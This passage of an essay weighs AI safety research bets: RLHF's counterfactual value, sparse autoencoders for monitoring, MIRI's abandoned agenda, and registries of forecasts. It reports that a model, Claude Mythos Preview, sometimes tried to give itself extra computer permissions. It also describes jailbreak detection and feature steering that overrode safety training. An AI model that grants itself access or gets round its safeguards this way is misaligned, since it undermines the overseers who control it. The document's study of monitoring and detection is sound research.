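The critic found this unconvincing because Schulman was himself concerned about safety. A better test would be whether companies with no connection to Christiano's circle had set up the method independently, and the critic knew of none. Academic researchers were interested, and Ouyang and colleagues list other groups that had used human feedback to train systems for dialogue, translation and story generation. But several of those papers appeared after 2017, so they may have drawn on the work whose influence we are trying to measure.

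Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed the technique anyway. If they would not have, the commenter said, the work did harm, because it made AI more useful and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that bringing things about sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

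He is right that the first half of the dilemma confuses "eventually" with "at the same time". Suppose a technique produces a value of v each year until something better replaces it, and a research bet makes it available d years sooner. The value that the bet added is

credit = v × d

If the technique is useful for ten years and the bet brought it forward by one year, the bet deserves credit for a tenth of the total value. A tenth of a very valuable technique could still easily be worth more than the research cost.

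The value of a year is not constant, though. Suppose very dangerous AI will arrive in year 10, and researchers need eight years to develop a safer technique from a basic one. If they get the basic technique in year 1, the safer one is ready in year 9. If they get it in year 3, the safer one is ready in year 11, which is too late, so a two-year delay loses the whole benefit of the safer technique. Christiano's defence of RLHF has the same structure, since he values RLHF mainly for the research it makes possible.

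However, extra years help little if researchers cannot use them. Christiano says that most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have let somebody else develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work on small models. He considers this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

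The formula applies to harm as well as benefit. If a researcher accepts little blame for a technique's side effects because others would have built it anyway, they have to reduce their credit for its benefits by the same proportion. Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which would bring powerful AI forward by a few days. The critic thought that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. The critic estimated total AI investment at roughly $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes this an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that figure, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

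These are rough guesses about a whole product, of which RLHF was one part. But even if both men agreed on the number of weeks, they would still have to decide whether getting RLHF earlier was worth having less time before powerful AI arrives. So two people can agree that Christiano correctly predicted that RLHF would work, but disagree about whether he should have worked on it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the search for readable features

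Companies may have needed RLHF to sell chatbots, but they had less commercial reason to study how chatbots work internally. A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. In one small model, the same neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The model probably has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

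A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these patterns, which they call features. It describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Training minimises

reconstruction error + α × total feature activity

The first term rewards an accurate description, and the second rewards using few features. The number α sets the balance between them.

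In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the method worked on small language models. They had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from sample texts, then tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active in other texts. The features scored better on average than neurons or the patterns that older methods found, although the advantage almost disappeared in the model's last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.57 for the first five features in one layer.

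On 4 October, Anthropic published similar results in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). It had split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In an accompanying post, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the company called this kind of interpretability one of its "longest-term research bets" on safety. It hoped eventually to monitor and steer its models from the inside, and felt for the first time that the next obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

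The engineering went well in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper about which the researcher Stephen Casper had published predictions in advance. The team extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, though about 65% of these were never active in a large sample of text. Some of the others concerned deception, security flaws and biological weapons. Increasing a feature's activity often changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. For example, increasing the activity of a feature for scam emails could make the model write one despite its safety training.

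Templeton and colleagues also compared steering with features to a simpler steering method, which needs only one or two examples of text with and without the concept. Features worked in all seven cases, and the simpler method worked in two. But they had picked those cases because features had already worked there, so only the simpler method could have failed. They said simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples. They also warned that researchers had no agreed way to tell whether the features were the right ones, and that finding all of them might take more computing power than training the model had.

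### A test on a practical task

Anthropic hoped to monitor models from the inside, but set no deadline or criterion for success. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, which had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tested them on a task against a competing method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to achieve something ambitious, such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods could not.

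Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. They compared a detector that could use only a few features with a linear probe, a simple detector that uses the model's raw internal activity. They trained both on about 4,000 requests with some jailbreaks and tested them on about 3,850 others with different ones. They expected the detector limited to a few features to have an advantage here, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

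The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, and it too did worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

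They did find one use for the method, which was exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They removed these differences, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder, since the probe might otherwise have learned them and done worse on new requests. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well. Their feature-based detectors also did worse than a standard baseline on average. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same project, these results were "substantially more negative" than those the team had shared a few months earlier.

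Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They would not have changed direction because of their own experiment alone, but several other projects had also had disappointing results. Those projects are not entirely independent evidence, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. Still, both had good reason to hope the method would work, which makes their negative results more believable.

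The method is still used, in a smaller role. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from June, describes it as a valuable tool for investigating worrying behaviour. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved badly, check which features were active, and use those features to monitor other conversations. This can produce millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or other irrelevant things. Anthropic has therefore tried averaging the model's activity over a whole turn before looking for features. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%. Both tests compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder, so they do not show that either is better than a simpler method.

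Explaining a model's behavior by its features can also mislead. Anthropic studied why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to give itself extra permissions on a computer, and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to reason that it should not go ahead.

Whether the bet succeeded depends on the criterion. Researchers found readable features in a commercial model within a year, as Anthropic had hoped. The features are somewhat useful for exploring a model's behaviour, but they did not beat a simpler alternative on the monitoring task that DeepMind chose. The developers' explanation of why the method works is also doubtful, since Smith and colleagues are unsure whether models contain a definite set of true concepts for an autoencoder to find. A funder who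 calls the bet a success in 2026 because Anthropic uses the method is applying an easier criterion than the one that justified the excitement in 2023.

### When several groups find the same thing

Cunningham's and Bricken's groups published within about a month of each other. If either had never started, the basic discovery would have come only weeks later, so by the formula above neither group can take much credit for its impact. Outsiders could not have done the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, because they had no access to the model's internal activity. But that access came from working at Anthropic, so it does not show skill at choosing research.

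Simultaneous discovery can still be good evidence that the idea was foreseeable. Suppose 20 groups each choose one of 50 plausible directions at random. The chance that at least two of them choose the direction that later succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ = 0.06

If the available evidence instead favoured this direction enough to give each group a 20% chance of choosing it, the probability that at least two would do so rises to 93%. Seeing two or more groups choose it therefore multiplies by about 15 the odds that the idea was foreseeable rather than a lucky guess.

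But the easier an idea was to foresee, the less we learn about the skill of the people who foresaw it. Suppose a highly skilled group has a 50% chance of choosing the right direction. If ordinary groups have a 2% chance, choosing it multiplies the odds that a group is highly skilled by 25, but if they have a 20% chance, it multiplies those odds by only 2.5. The best evidence of skill would be an idea that a few groups with good records all chose and that most others, with the same information, rejected.

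The factor of 15 also assumes that the groups chose independently, but these two were both responding to a 2022 paper, also from Anthropic, which showed small networks storing more concepts than they had neurons. According to Templeton and colleagues, this paper prompted several attempts to recover the concepts with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Those methods date from the 1990s, and another team had applied one to a language model in 2021. The 2022 paper made the next step fairly obvious, so more of the credit for foresight may belong to whoever chose to do that research.

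The groups also depended on a recent advance made by others. Cunningham and colleagues could score features by the hundred because OpenAI had shown earlier in 2023 that GPT-4 could write and test the descriptions. An equally sensible group trying this two years earlier would have had to read the features by hand, and might have given up. Advances like this often explain why several groups succeed at once, and why people who had the same idea earlier get no credit.

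### Can a failed bet have been a good one?

Researchers rarely announce that their main programme has failed, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, did so in December 2020. The programme, begun in 2017, sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than today's machine learning. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year on this and other work.

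Soares gave three possible reasons for the failure and did not know which was right. MIRI may have carried out the project badly, the problem may have been too hard, or the underlying theory may have been wrong. Poor execution is weak evidence about whether the direction was promising. Working on a problem that was too hard could still have been a good bet if MIRI knew that the odds were long and the possible benefit was large enough. A mistaken theory counts against the choice only if a careful person could have noticed the mistake in 2017.

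The failure alone is weak evidence about whether the bet was good. Suppose a good bet of this kind had a 10% chance of success and a bad one had a 1% chance. Failure multiplies the odds that the bet was good by 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91, so someone who started at 50% should move only to 48%. If MIRI had claimed in 2017 that it had a 90% chance, failure would have been strong evidence against that claim. MIRI mentions no such probability in its 2020 account, though it recalls that in 2019 it thought it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with its concrete results.

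There is a reasonable case that MIRI's bet was good. Most other safety researchers were working with ordinary machine learning, so their projects could all fail together if it proved impossible to make safe. MIRI's project hedged against that. The case against the bet is that it needed an alternative to machine learning that was both safer and practical enough to build, at a time when machine learning was improving quickly. People could fairly say they had better judgment if they can show that they thought such an alternative was very unlikely in 2017, and for reasons that turned out to matter.

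MIRI made a separate decision to stop, partly because progress was too slow given how soon it thought very advanced AI might arrive. Some of its researchers still hoped to rescue the theory. By stopping after about four years, the leadership freed people to work on something else, which is valuable even if we never learn whether the theory was right.

A failed project can also help other researchers if they find out what went wrong. Smith and colleagues described their tasks, data and results, so another team could avoid repeating the failure or try to fix the method. But MIRI kept most of this research private by default. Outsiders know it failed but cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and someone with the same idea might spend another four years on it.

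## What do predictions registered in advance add?

Outsiders could learn more from MIRI's failed programme if MIRI had published, in 2017, how likely it thought success was and what intermediate results it expected. Those would have been registered predictions, which are dated forecasts recorded before the result is known, with a stated rule for scoring them.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters that a prediction was made before the result was known. In the 19th century, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether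 imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, strengthens the hypothesis.

### Calling a hundred coin tosses

Maher (1988) defends prediction with a thought experiment in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, then reports the results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both people assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

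Maher argues that the correct calls are evidence about the second person's method. He simplifies by assuming that a method is either completely reliable or no better than guessing. Suppose we start with a one in a billion chance that somebody can foresee coin tosses. A guesser would get 99 right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the correct calls multiply the odds that the method is reliable by that number and leave practically no doubt. Anyone can read back results they have already seen, so the odds that the first person's method is reliable don't change.

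Research forecasts come in much shorter runs. If an ordinary forecaster has a chance q of being right on each question, and n answers all turn out right, then on Maher's assumption

odds of a reliable method afterwards = odds before × (1/q)ⁿ

With even-odds questions and a 5% starting probability, three correct answers raise the probability to 30%, and ten raise it to 98%. If the questions are so easy that anyone would be right 99% of the time, ten correct answers raise it only to about 5.5%.

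Maher thinks scientists reason this way in practice. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev arranged the 62 known chemical elements in a table and predicted three more to fill its gaps. Chemists were sceptical, but became much more confident in the remaining two predictions after someone else discovered the first of the three elements, gallium. Adding one element to the 62 already in the table could hardly have made such a difference, so Maher concludes that the discovery changed their opinion of Mendeleyev's method of looking for patterns. He adds that the timing of a prediction would not matter if people already knew for certain how reliable the method was.

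Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference another way. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the theory so closely to the data that it also fits the accidents in them. Suppose a funder looks back at five projects, three of which succeeded, and checks 20 features, such as whether the team was academic or the leader had a PhD. If each feature is as random as a coin toss, it has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the successes from the failures, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%, so the funder will probably find a rule that fits all five results but doesn't help predict new ones.

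Explanations fitted to results after the fact can still be well supported. The philosopher Colin Howson gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn and uses them to estimate the share of black tickets in it. The estimate comes entirely from the data, but with only one number to adjust, there is little room for overfitting. According to the review *State of the field*, defenders of prediction now largely agree that data a theory was built to fit give it some support, but argue that successful predictions give it more.

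Statisticians often guard against overfitting by holding back some data while they make a rule, then testing the rule on that data. A research agenda is carried out only once, so there is usually nothing to hold back. A dated prediction is the nearest substitute. The date has to be public, because someone who claims afterwards to have foreseen 99 coin tosses has given no more evidence of foresight than someone who reads out the recorded results.

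### Forecasting what a maze-solving network had learned

The Long-Term Future Fund backed Alex Turner's work on impact measures in 2019. He later tried to collect predictions in advance for a whole project. His team studied a neural network that other researchers had trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to some cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area at the top right. The team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and how the network represented its goals. Turner favoured "shard theory", which holds that training gives an AI system several goals that become active in different situations, rather than one it always pursues.

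The team members recorded their own predictions as they worked. After the first phase, Turner published a list of questions as TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, and invited readers to answer before seeing the results. He promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive, and asked readers not to treat the announcement itself as a sign that the methods had worked. He also wrote that a wrong prediction should not make someone look worse than a person who never made one. Among other things, he asked for the probability that:

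- a simple probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy;
- the team could make the mouse reach the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often without making it much worse at reaching the top-right corner;
- the team could send the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally);
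- the network had a single objective, several goals that depended on context, or "something else weirder".

Two of the readers who replied disagreed sharply. One assigned 0.5% to a single objective and 99% to something weirder, and said that the option of several goals depended on the definition. The other assigned 80% to a single objective, 15% to several goals and 5% to something weirder. The first thought there was a 35% chance that editing 0.01% of the activations would be enough to redirect the mouse, and the second thought the chance was 1%.

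The results appeared within two weeks, in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). That October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) added tests in a paper with the same title. They found 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese. Changing just one of 32,768 activations often drew the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This looks like a success for the first reader, but the method did not work for arbitrary places. Asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left half of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability of each step towards the target, which rose from 0.647 with one edited activation to 0.695 with 11. We can't tell from that average whether the edits would work in 75% of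 mazes, so the question still has no clear answer.

The question about goals is even harder to score. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals. They used three distances in the maze to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy on held-out mazes. Always predicting cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. But Turner's team had also written that the goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", and that it was a mistake to dismiss the mouse's other behaviour as exceptions. The first reader could reasonably argue that this was the weirder option.

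The table shows how much the choice matters. It uses Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, which also works for questions with more than two options. It assigns the first reader's unallocated 0.5% to the middle option and includes a third reader who also replied.

| Forecaster | Single objective | Several goals | Something weirder | Score if "several goals" is right | Score if "something weirder" is right |
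|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 1.97 | 0.00 |
| Second reader | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| Third reader | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second reader would have done better by guessing, whichever answer is right. The first reader was either the most accurate of the four or almost as wrong as possible, depending on who interprets the results.

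Turner promised a retrospective when he published the questions, and the team promised a review of its own predictions when it published the results, but no scorecard seems to have followed. Turner told one reader that the team did not have answers to all the questions, some of which he had included to avoid revealing what it had found.

It is also hard to give the team credit for some of its own predictions. Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began. It would test whether the mouse's straight-line distance from the cheese affected its behaviour, even after accounting for the number of steps it would have to walk. The first analysis showed the effect that shard theory had led him to expect. In a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance did not improve some of the team's statistical predictions, so the same question might have been answered "yes" in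 March and "unclear" a month later. For the most striking finding, the single activation that redirects the mouse, Turner was so eager to try it that he forgot to write down a prediction.

Turner did record a 60% probability that a related technique could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. The technique adds or subtracts a fixed pattern of activity while the model runs, and he had seen it work on only a few mazes. He and his colleagues published the history of his forecast, which shows that he cut it to 35% on 4 March 2023, then raised it to 65% five days later after seeing more results and related work. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that it had steered into talking constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge, and Turner claimed credit for having foreseen the importance of such methods. If the prediction came true, the squared error was 0.16 for the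 60% forecast, 0.42 for 35% and 0.12 for 65%. It was a good early call, but someone would have to decide whether making a model talk constantly about a bridge counts as changing its values. We would also need to know what other researchers thought at the time.

### Ten predictions about one paper

In May 2024, Stephen Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. The paper, by Templeton and colleagues, came out later that month. The page for *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, reproduces his list, and the table gives a shortened version.

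| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it happen, according to Casper? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people inspect what activates the features | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model through the autoencoder, beating standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that running a model through its autoencoder removes unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
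| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs that the autoencoder describes badly | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, not chosen because the features suggested them | 5% | No |

Casper then scored the paper, adding 1 − p points for each predicted thing it did, where p was the probability he had given, and subtracting p points for each one it did not do. The total was −0.74, and he wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

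If x is 1 for each thing that happened and 0 for each that did not, both rules amount to x − p. The total is therefore the number of things that happened minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper expected 3.74 of the ten predictions to come true on average. If the predictions are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p) over all ten, which is 1.04, and the standard deviation is 1.02. The paper's count of three was about 0.7 standard deviations below expectations. Casper's own probabilities imply a 43% chance of three or fewer, so the score is little evidence that the paper was disappointing.

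The three likely items contributed +0.26 to the score and the seven unlikely ones −1.00. Casper had singled out the seven because most of them would show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods, and he expected one of them to happen on average. The chance that none would happen was 33% if they were independent, and higher if they depended on a common cause. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would write a paper about practical applications. If it did, each of the seven would be twice as likely as Casper predicted, and if it didn't, none of them could happen. Casper's ten probabilities would be the same, but the chance that none of the seven would happen would rise to 54%.

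Casper also wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability research was "safety washing", work that makes a company look safer without making its AI safer. The score adds almost no evidence for that suspicion. He argued more convincingly that Anthropic kept publishing hand-picked demonstrations when it should have been testing its methods fairly against others. That criticism does not depend on the ten probabilities, and tests Google DeepMind published in 2025 gave it some support.

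The sign of the score also depends on one judgment that Casper made himself. A reader asked whether the paper's examples of steering the model should count as a practical task. Casper replied that nobody had compared them with other methods on edits chosen beforehand. Templeton and colleagues had compared steering by features with a simpler method, but only in cases where features had already worked. If an outside judge had decided that this comparison was enough for the harmful-behaviour item, the score would have been +0.26. Casper's interpretation is probably better, but a critic should not make the final decision on whether the work he is criticising met his expectations.

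This kind of score is also higher when the forecaster expects less. If Casper had expected five of the ten things, the same paper would have scored −2. The score compares the paper with his expectations, whereas the Brier score measures how accurate his forecasts were. His Brier score was 0.022, which is excellent. However, he noted that researchers had already done the first three things. Someone who knew only that would have scored 0.010 by giving those three 90% and the other seven 10%, or 0.040 with 80% and 20%. We therefore can't tell from these ten forecasts whether Casper had any special insight.

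Later in 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Their probabilities added up to 1.65, which is the number he expected to come true on average. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, objected that if his colleagues achieved any one of the eight, they would probably publish it by itself. He thought the expected number should be well below one, and recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date, because how researchers divide their results into papers is fairly arbitrary. Casper agreed this was a good point, and promised not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing and did it well.

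### Markets on research results

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A price of 16% of that amount can be read as a 16% probability, because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying. A market can therefore provide a forecast from people who did not write the question.

The Manifold question on Casper's list asked whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten things by 26 May 2025, using a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven. An earlier copy of the page shows a market probability of 16%. The market's creator later wrote that he presumed researchers had not reached eight, left a short time for objections, and resolved the question "no" on 2 June.

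We can learn little about the research from this result, because the answer would have been "no" whether researchers had achieved three of the ten things or seven. Ten separate questions would have distinguished these cases. The price was also a rough estimate, because the market had only 18 traders and the most successful made a profit of 237 units of play money. At a price of 16%, a trader who was certain of "no" could stake 84 units to win 16, a return of 19%, but would have to leave the stake in the market until it closed. Many people would not bother, so the price of an unlikely event can stay too high.

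Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind set up a similar question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The question was whether anyone would, within a year, use sparse autoencoders or a related method to beat the best alternatives on a practical task. In late 2024 the forecast was 63%. Casper praised the rules but thought the figure surprisingly low. Soon afterwards, Nanda's own team reported that a simpler method did better on the task it had chosen. One result doesn't refute a 63% forecast about the whole field, but the forecast at least shows that the negative finding was not obvious beforehand, which researchers' later memories of their expectations could not have established.

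### What a registry of research agendas would need

The Social Science Prediction Platform, launched in 2020, lets researchers ask others to predict a study's results before they are known. Researchers can later use these forecasts to show whether a finding was surprising, which helps when readers claim to have known it all along. A null result (a finding of no effect) also becomes more interesting if most experts had predicted a large effect.

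AI safety does not seem to have an established equivalent of this platform. Turner's readers answered in blog comments, in private documents and on another forecasting site, and one worried that this would make it hard to know what the community had predicted. The platform's approach would work well for a single safety experiment, but a research agenda is harder to register because it lasts for years, its methods change, and its supporters may not agree on what would count as success.

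A registry for agendas would first need questions with dates and measurable criteria. The following versions of Turner's and Casper's questions illustrate the difference:

| Original question | What a judge would have to decide | A version that is easier to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network have several context-dependent goals? | When several goals become "something weirder" | Will three named distances predict the mouse's choice in at least 80% of 1,000 new mazes? |
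| Will the next paper fix a harmful behaviour competitively? | Which paper counts, and what it must beat | By 31 May 2025, will a published test show that the method beats fine-tuning on a list of behaviours fixed beforehand? |
| Can the technique change a language model's values? | What counts as a value | Will it change the answers to a named questionnaire by 20 points without lowering scores on a named general test by more than 2? |

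The more precise questions are also narrower. Predicting the mouse's choice from three distances doesn't prove that the network has goals. A registry could keep both the narrow question and the broader claim, with researchers explaining in advance how the measurable answer would change their opinion of the claim. One of Turner's readers suggested something similar when he asked whether the team had written down what it expected if a particular assumption was true and if it was false. Otherwise, he warned, people can explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumptions they like best.

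Someone other than the author should then decide the answers. The judge need not be an expert on everything, but should see the question and the evidence without knowing who forecast what. For a disputed case such as "something weirder", two judges could decide separately, and the registry could publish both decisions if they differ. The registry should also keep every version of a forecast with its date. Turner's changes from 60% to 35% to 65% are useful information that we have only because he chose to publish them.

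The registry would also need comparison forecasts, ideally from people who had seen the same pilot results as the author, because an author who beats outsiders may just know more about the project. A simple rule such as "what worked before will work again" would be the minimum standard to beat.

Finally, every entry should end with a published result, even if the work failed or stopped. Turner's promise to publish whatever he found was a good start, but he kept it for the experiments and apparently not for the forecasts. A registry could ask for the data needed to answer the questions when a project ends, and mark entries as overdue if nothing arrives. Without such a rule, researchers could register 20 agendas and later publicize only the three that worked.

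A registry would also let researchers build a record faster than they can through their own research, because they could forecast other people's agendas too. With five questions per agenda and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, each agenda is worth about 2.3 independent questions. Telling a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes 142 independent questions, and therefore 63 agendas. Nobody runs that many agendas in a career, but an active researcher could forecast them in a few years. The record would show how well someone predicts the results of other people's work, which may differ from the ability to choose a good agenda of one's own.

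### Would researchers learn to play the system?

Forecasters can get good Brier scores, where lower is better, by answering easy questions. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 99% chance has an expected score of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, while one who correctly gives events a 50% chance can expect 0.25. A researcher who wanted a good score would therefore run experiments with obvious results, although the uncertain experiments are usually the ones worth running. Scoring people by how much they improve on the comparison forecasts for the same question solves this, because nobody gains anything when everyone gives 99%. People could still choose only the questions where they have an advantage, so the registry should ask all forecasters to answer a common set.

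The most important questions, such as whether an agenda will make a much more capable AI system safe, will resolve late or never, so registered predictions can only cover earlier signs. A sign is more informative the more its probability depends on whether the agenda will work. Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of eventually working. If a sign has an 80% chance of appearing when the agenda will work and a 40% chance when it won't, seeing it raises the probability that the agenda will work to 33%. If the two chances are 95% and 90%, the probability rises only to 21%, even though whoever predicted the sign can record another correct prediction. An agenda's supporters and critics should therefore choose the questions together and look for those on which they disagree most.

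The online bibliography *‘forecasting’ directory* lists a 2023 paper by Srinivasan and colleagues on "self-resolving" markets, which reward forecasts about outcomes that cannot be verified. Any such method has to score forecasts without the real outcome, for example by comparing them with later forecasts. In AI safety, this could reward people for predicting their colleagues' opinions, the same weakness we saw in tests that measure agreement.

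Authors can also make their own predictions come true. A team that predicts it will release a tool by June can work weekends to finish it. This is harmless, and a funder would be pleased to get the tool, but the correct forecast shows control over the project rather than foresight. A team that predicts a method will fail can stop trying to improve it, which could do real damage. The same bibliography lists work by Oesterheld and colleagues on keeping forecasters honest when their forecasts affect the outcome.

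A registry could reduce the problem by scoring predictions about what a team will deliver separately from predictions about what its experiments will show, and by giving more weight to questions that other groups' results will settle. It could also keep the author's forecast sealed until the work ends, so that colleagues running the experiments don't know which result would make the author look good. A determined author could still choose the data or abandon an experiment that is going badly, but a public record would let others see whether the author's predictions come true much more often in their own laboratory than elsewhere.

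## How could a funder keep records that measure its own skill?

A registry of forecasts would help show who predicts research results well. But a funder's main skill is choosing among applications, and to test that skill, it also has to track what happened to the ones it rejected. Suppose a safety funder makes 30 grants and lists the 30 applications it rejected most narrowly. Three years later, about 45% of the funded projects have succeeded, compared with 30% of the rejected ones, which went ahead with other funding or none.

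The funder seems to have chosen well, but the gap of 15 percentage points is too uncertain to confirm that. Its standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/30 + 0.30 × 0.70/30) = 0.123, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.123, or about 24 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from 39 points in favour of the grants to 9 points in favour of the rejected applications.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the number of projects needed in each group is

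n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.15² = 160

Earlier tests used a cutoff of 1.645 instead of 1.96 because they checked only for good results. A funder should also want to know if the proposals it rejected did better than the ones it funded, so the sample sizes in this section allow for a gap in either direction. At 30 grants a year, reaching 160 grants takes more than five years, and longer if many of them succeed or fail together.

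### Did the money or the choice make the difference?

Even a precise gap would not measure skill at choosing, because the funded projects also had the funder's money. Let x be the share of the rejected projects that would have succeeded with a grant. Then

gap = (45% − x) + (x − 30%)

The part 45% − x compares two groups that both have money, so it reflects the funder's choice. The part x − 30% compares the same projects with and without money. The funder knows the 45% and the 30% but not x, and the same gap of 15 points could mean very different things:

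| Rejected projects that would have succeeded with a grant (x) | Points due to the money | Points due to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 5 |
| 45% | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | −5 |

In the last row, the funder would have done better by funding the other 30. Near-threshold studies like the Dutch one estimate the effect of money by comparing applicants with almost equal scores, so they can't show whether a higher score means a better project.

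Some rejected applicants will also find another funder. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the events a study has to plan for. If half the rejected projects get money elsewhere, x − 30% measures only what this funder's grant adds to the support available anyway. That number is smaller, but it is the one the fund's donors should care about.

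A funder can also be very good at predicting which projects will succeed and still waste its money. An established laboratory with an 80% chance of success might have an 85% chance with a grant, while a newcomer's chance might rise from 10% to 40%. Funding the laboratory gives a better hit rate, but funding the newcomer does six times as much good if their successes are equally valuable. To find out whether its scores identify the projects that grants help most, a funder needs to compare the results of funded and unfunded projects with similar scores.

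### Drawing a few grants by lot

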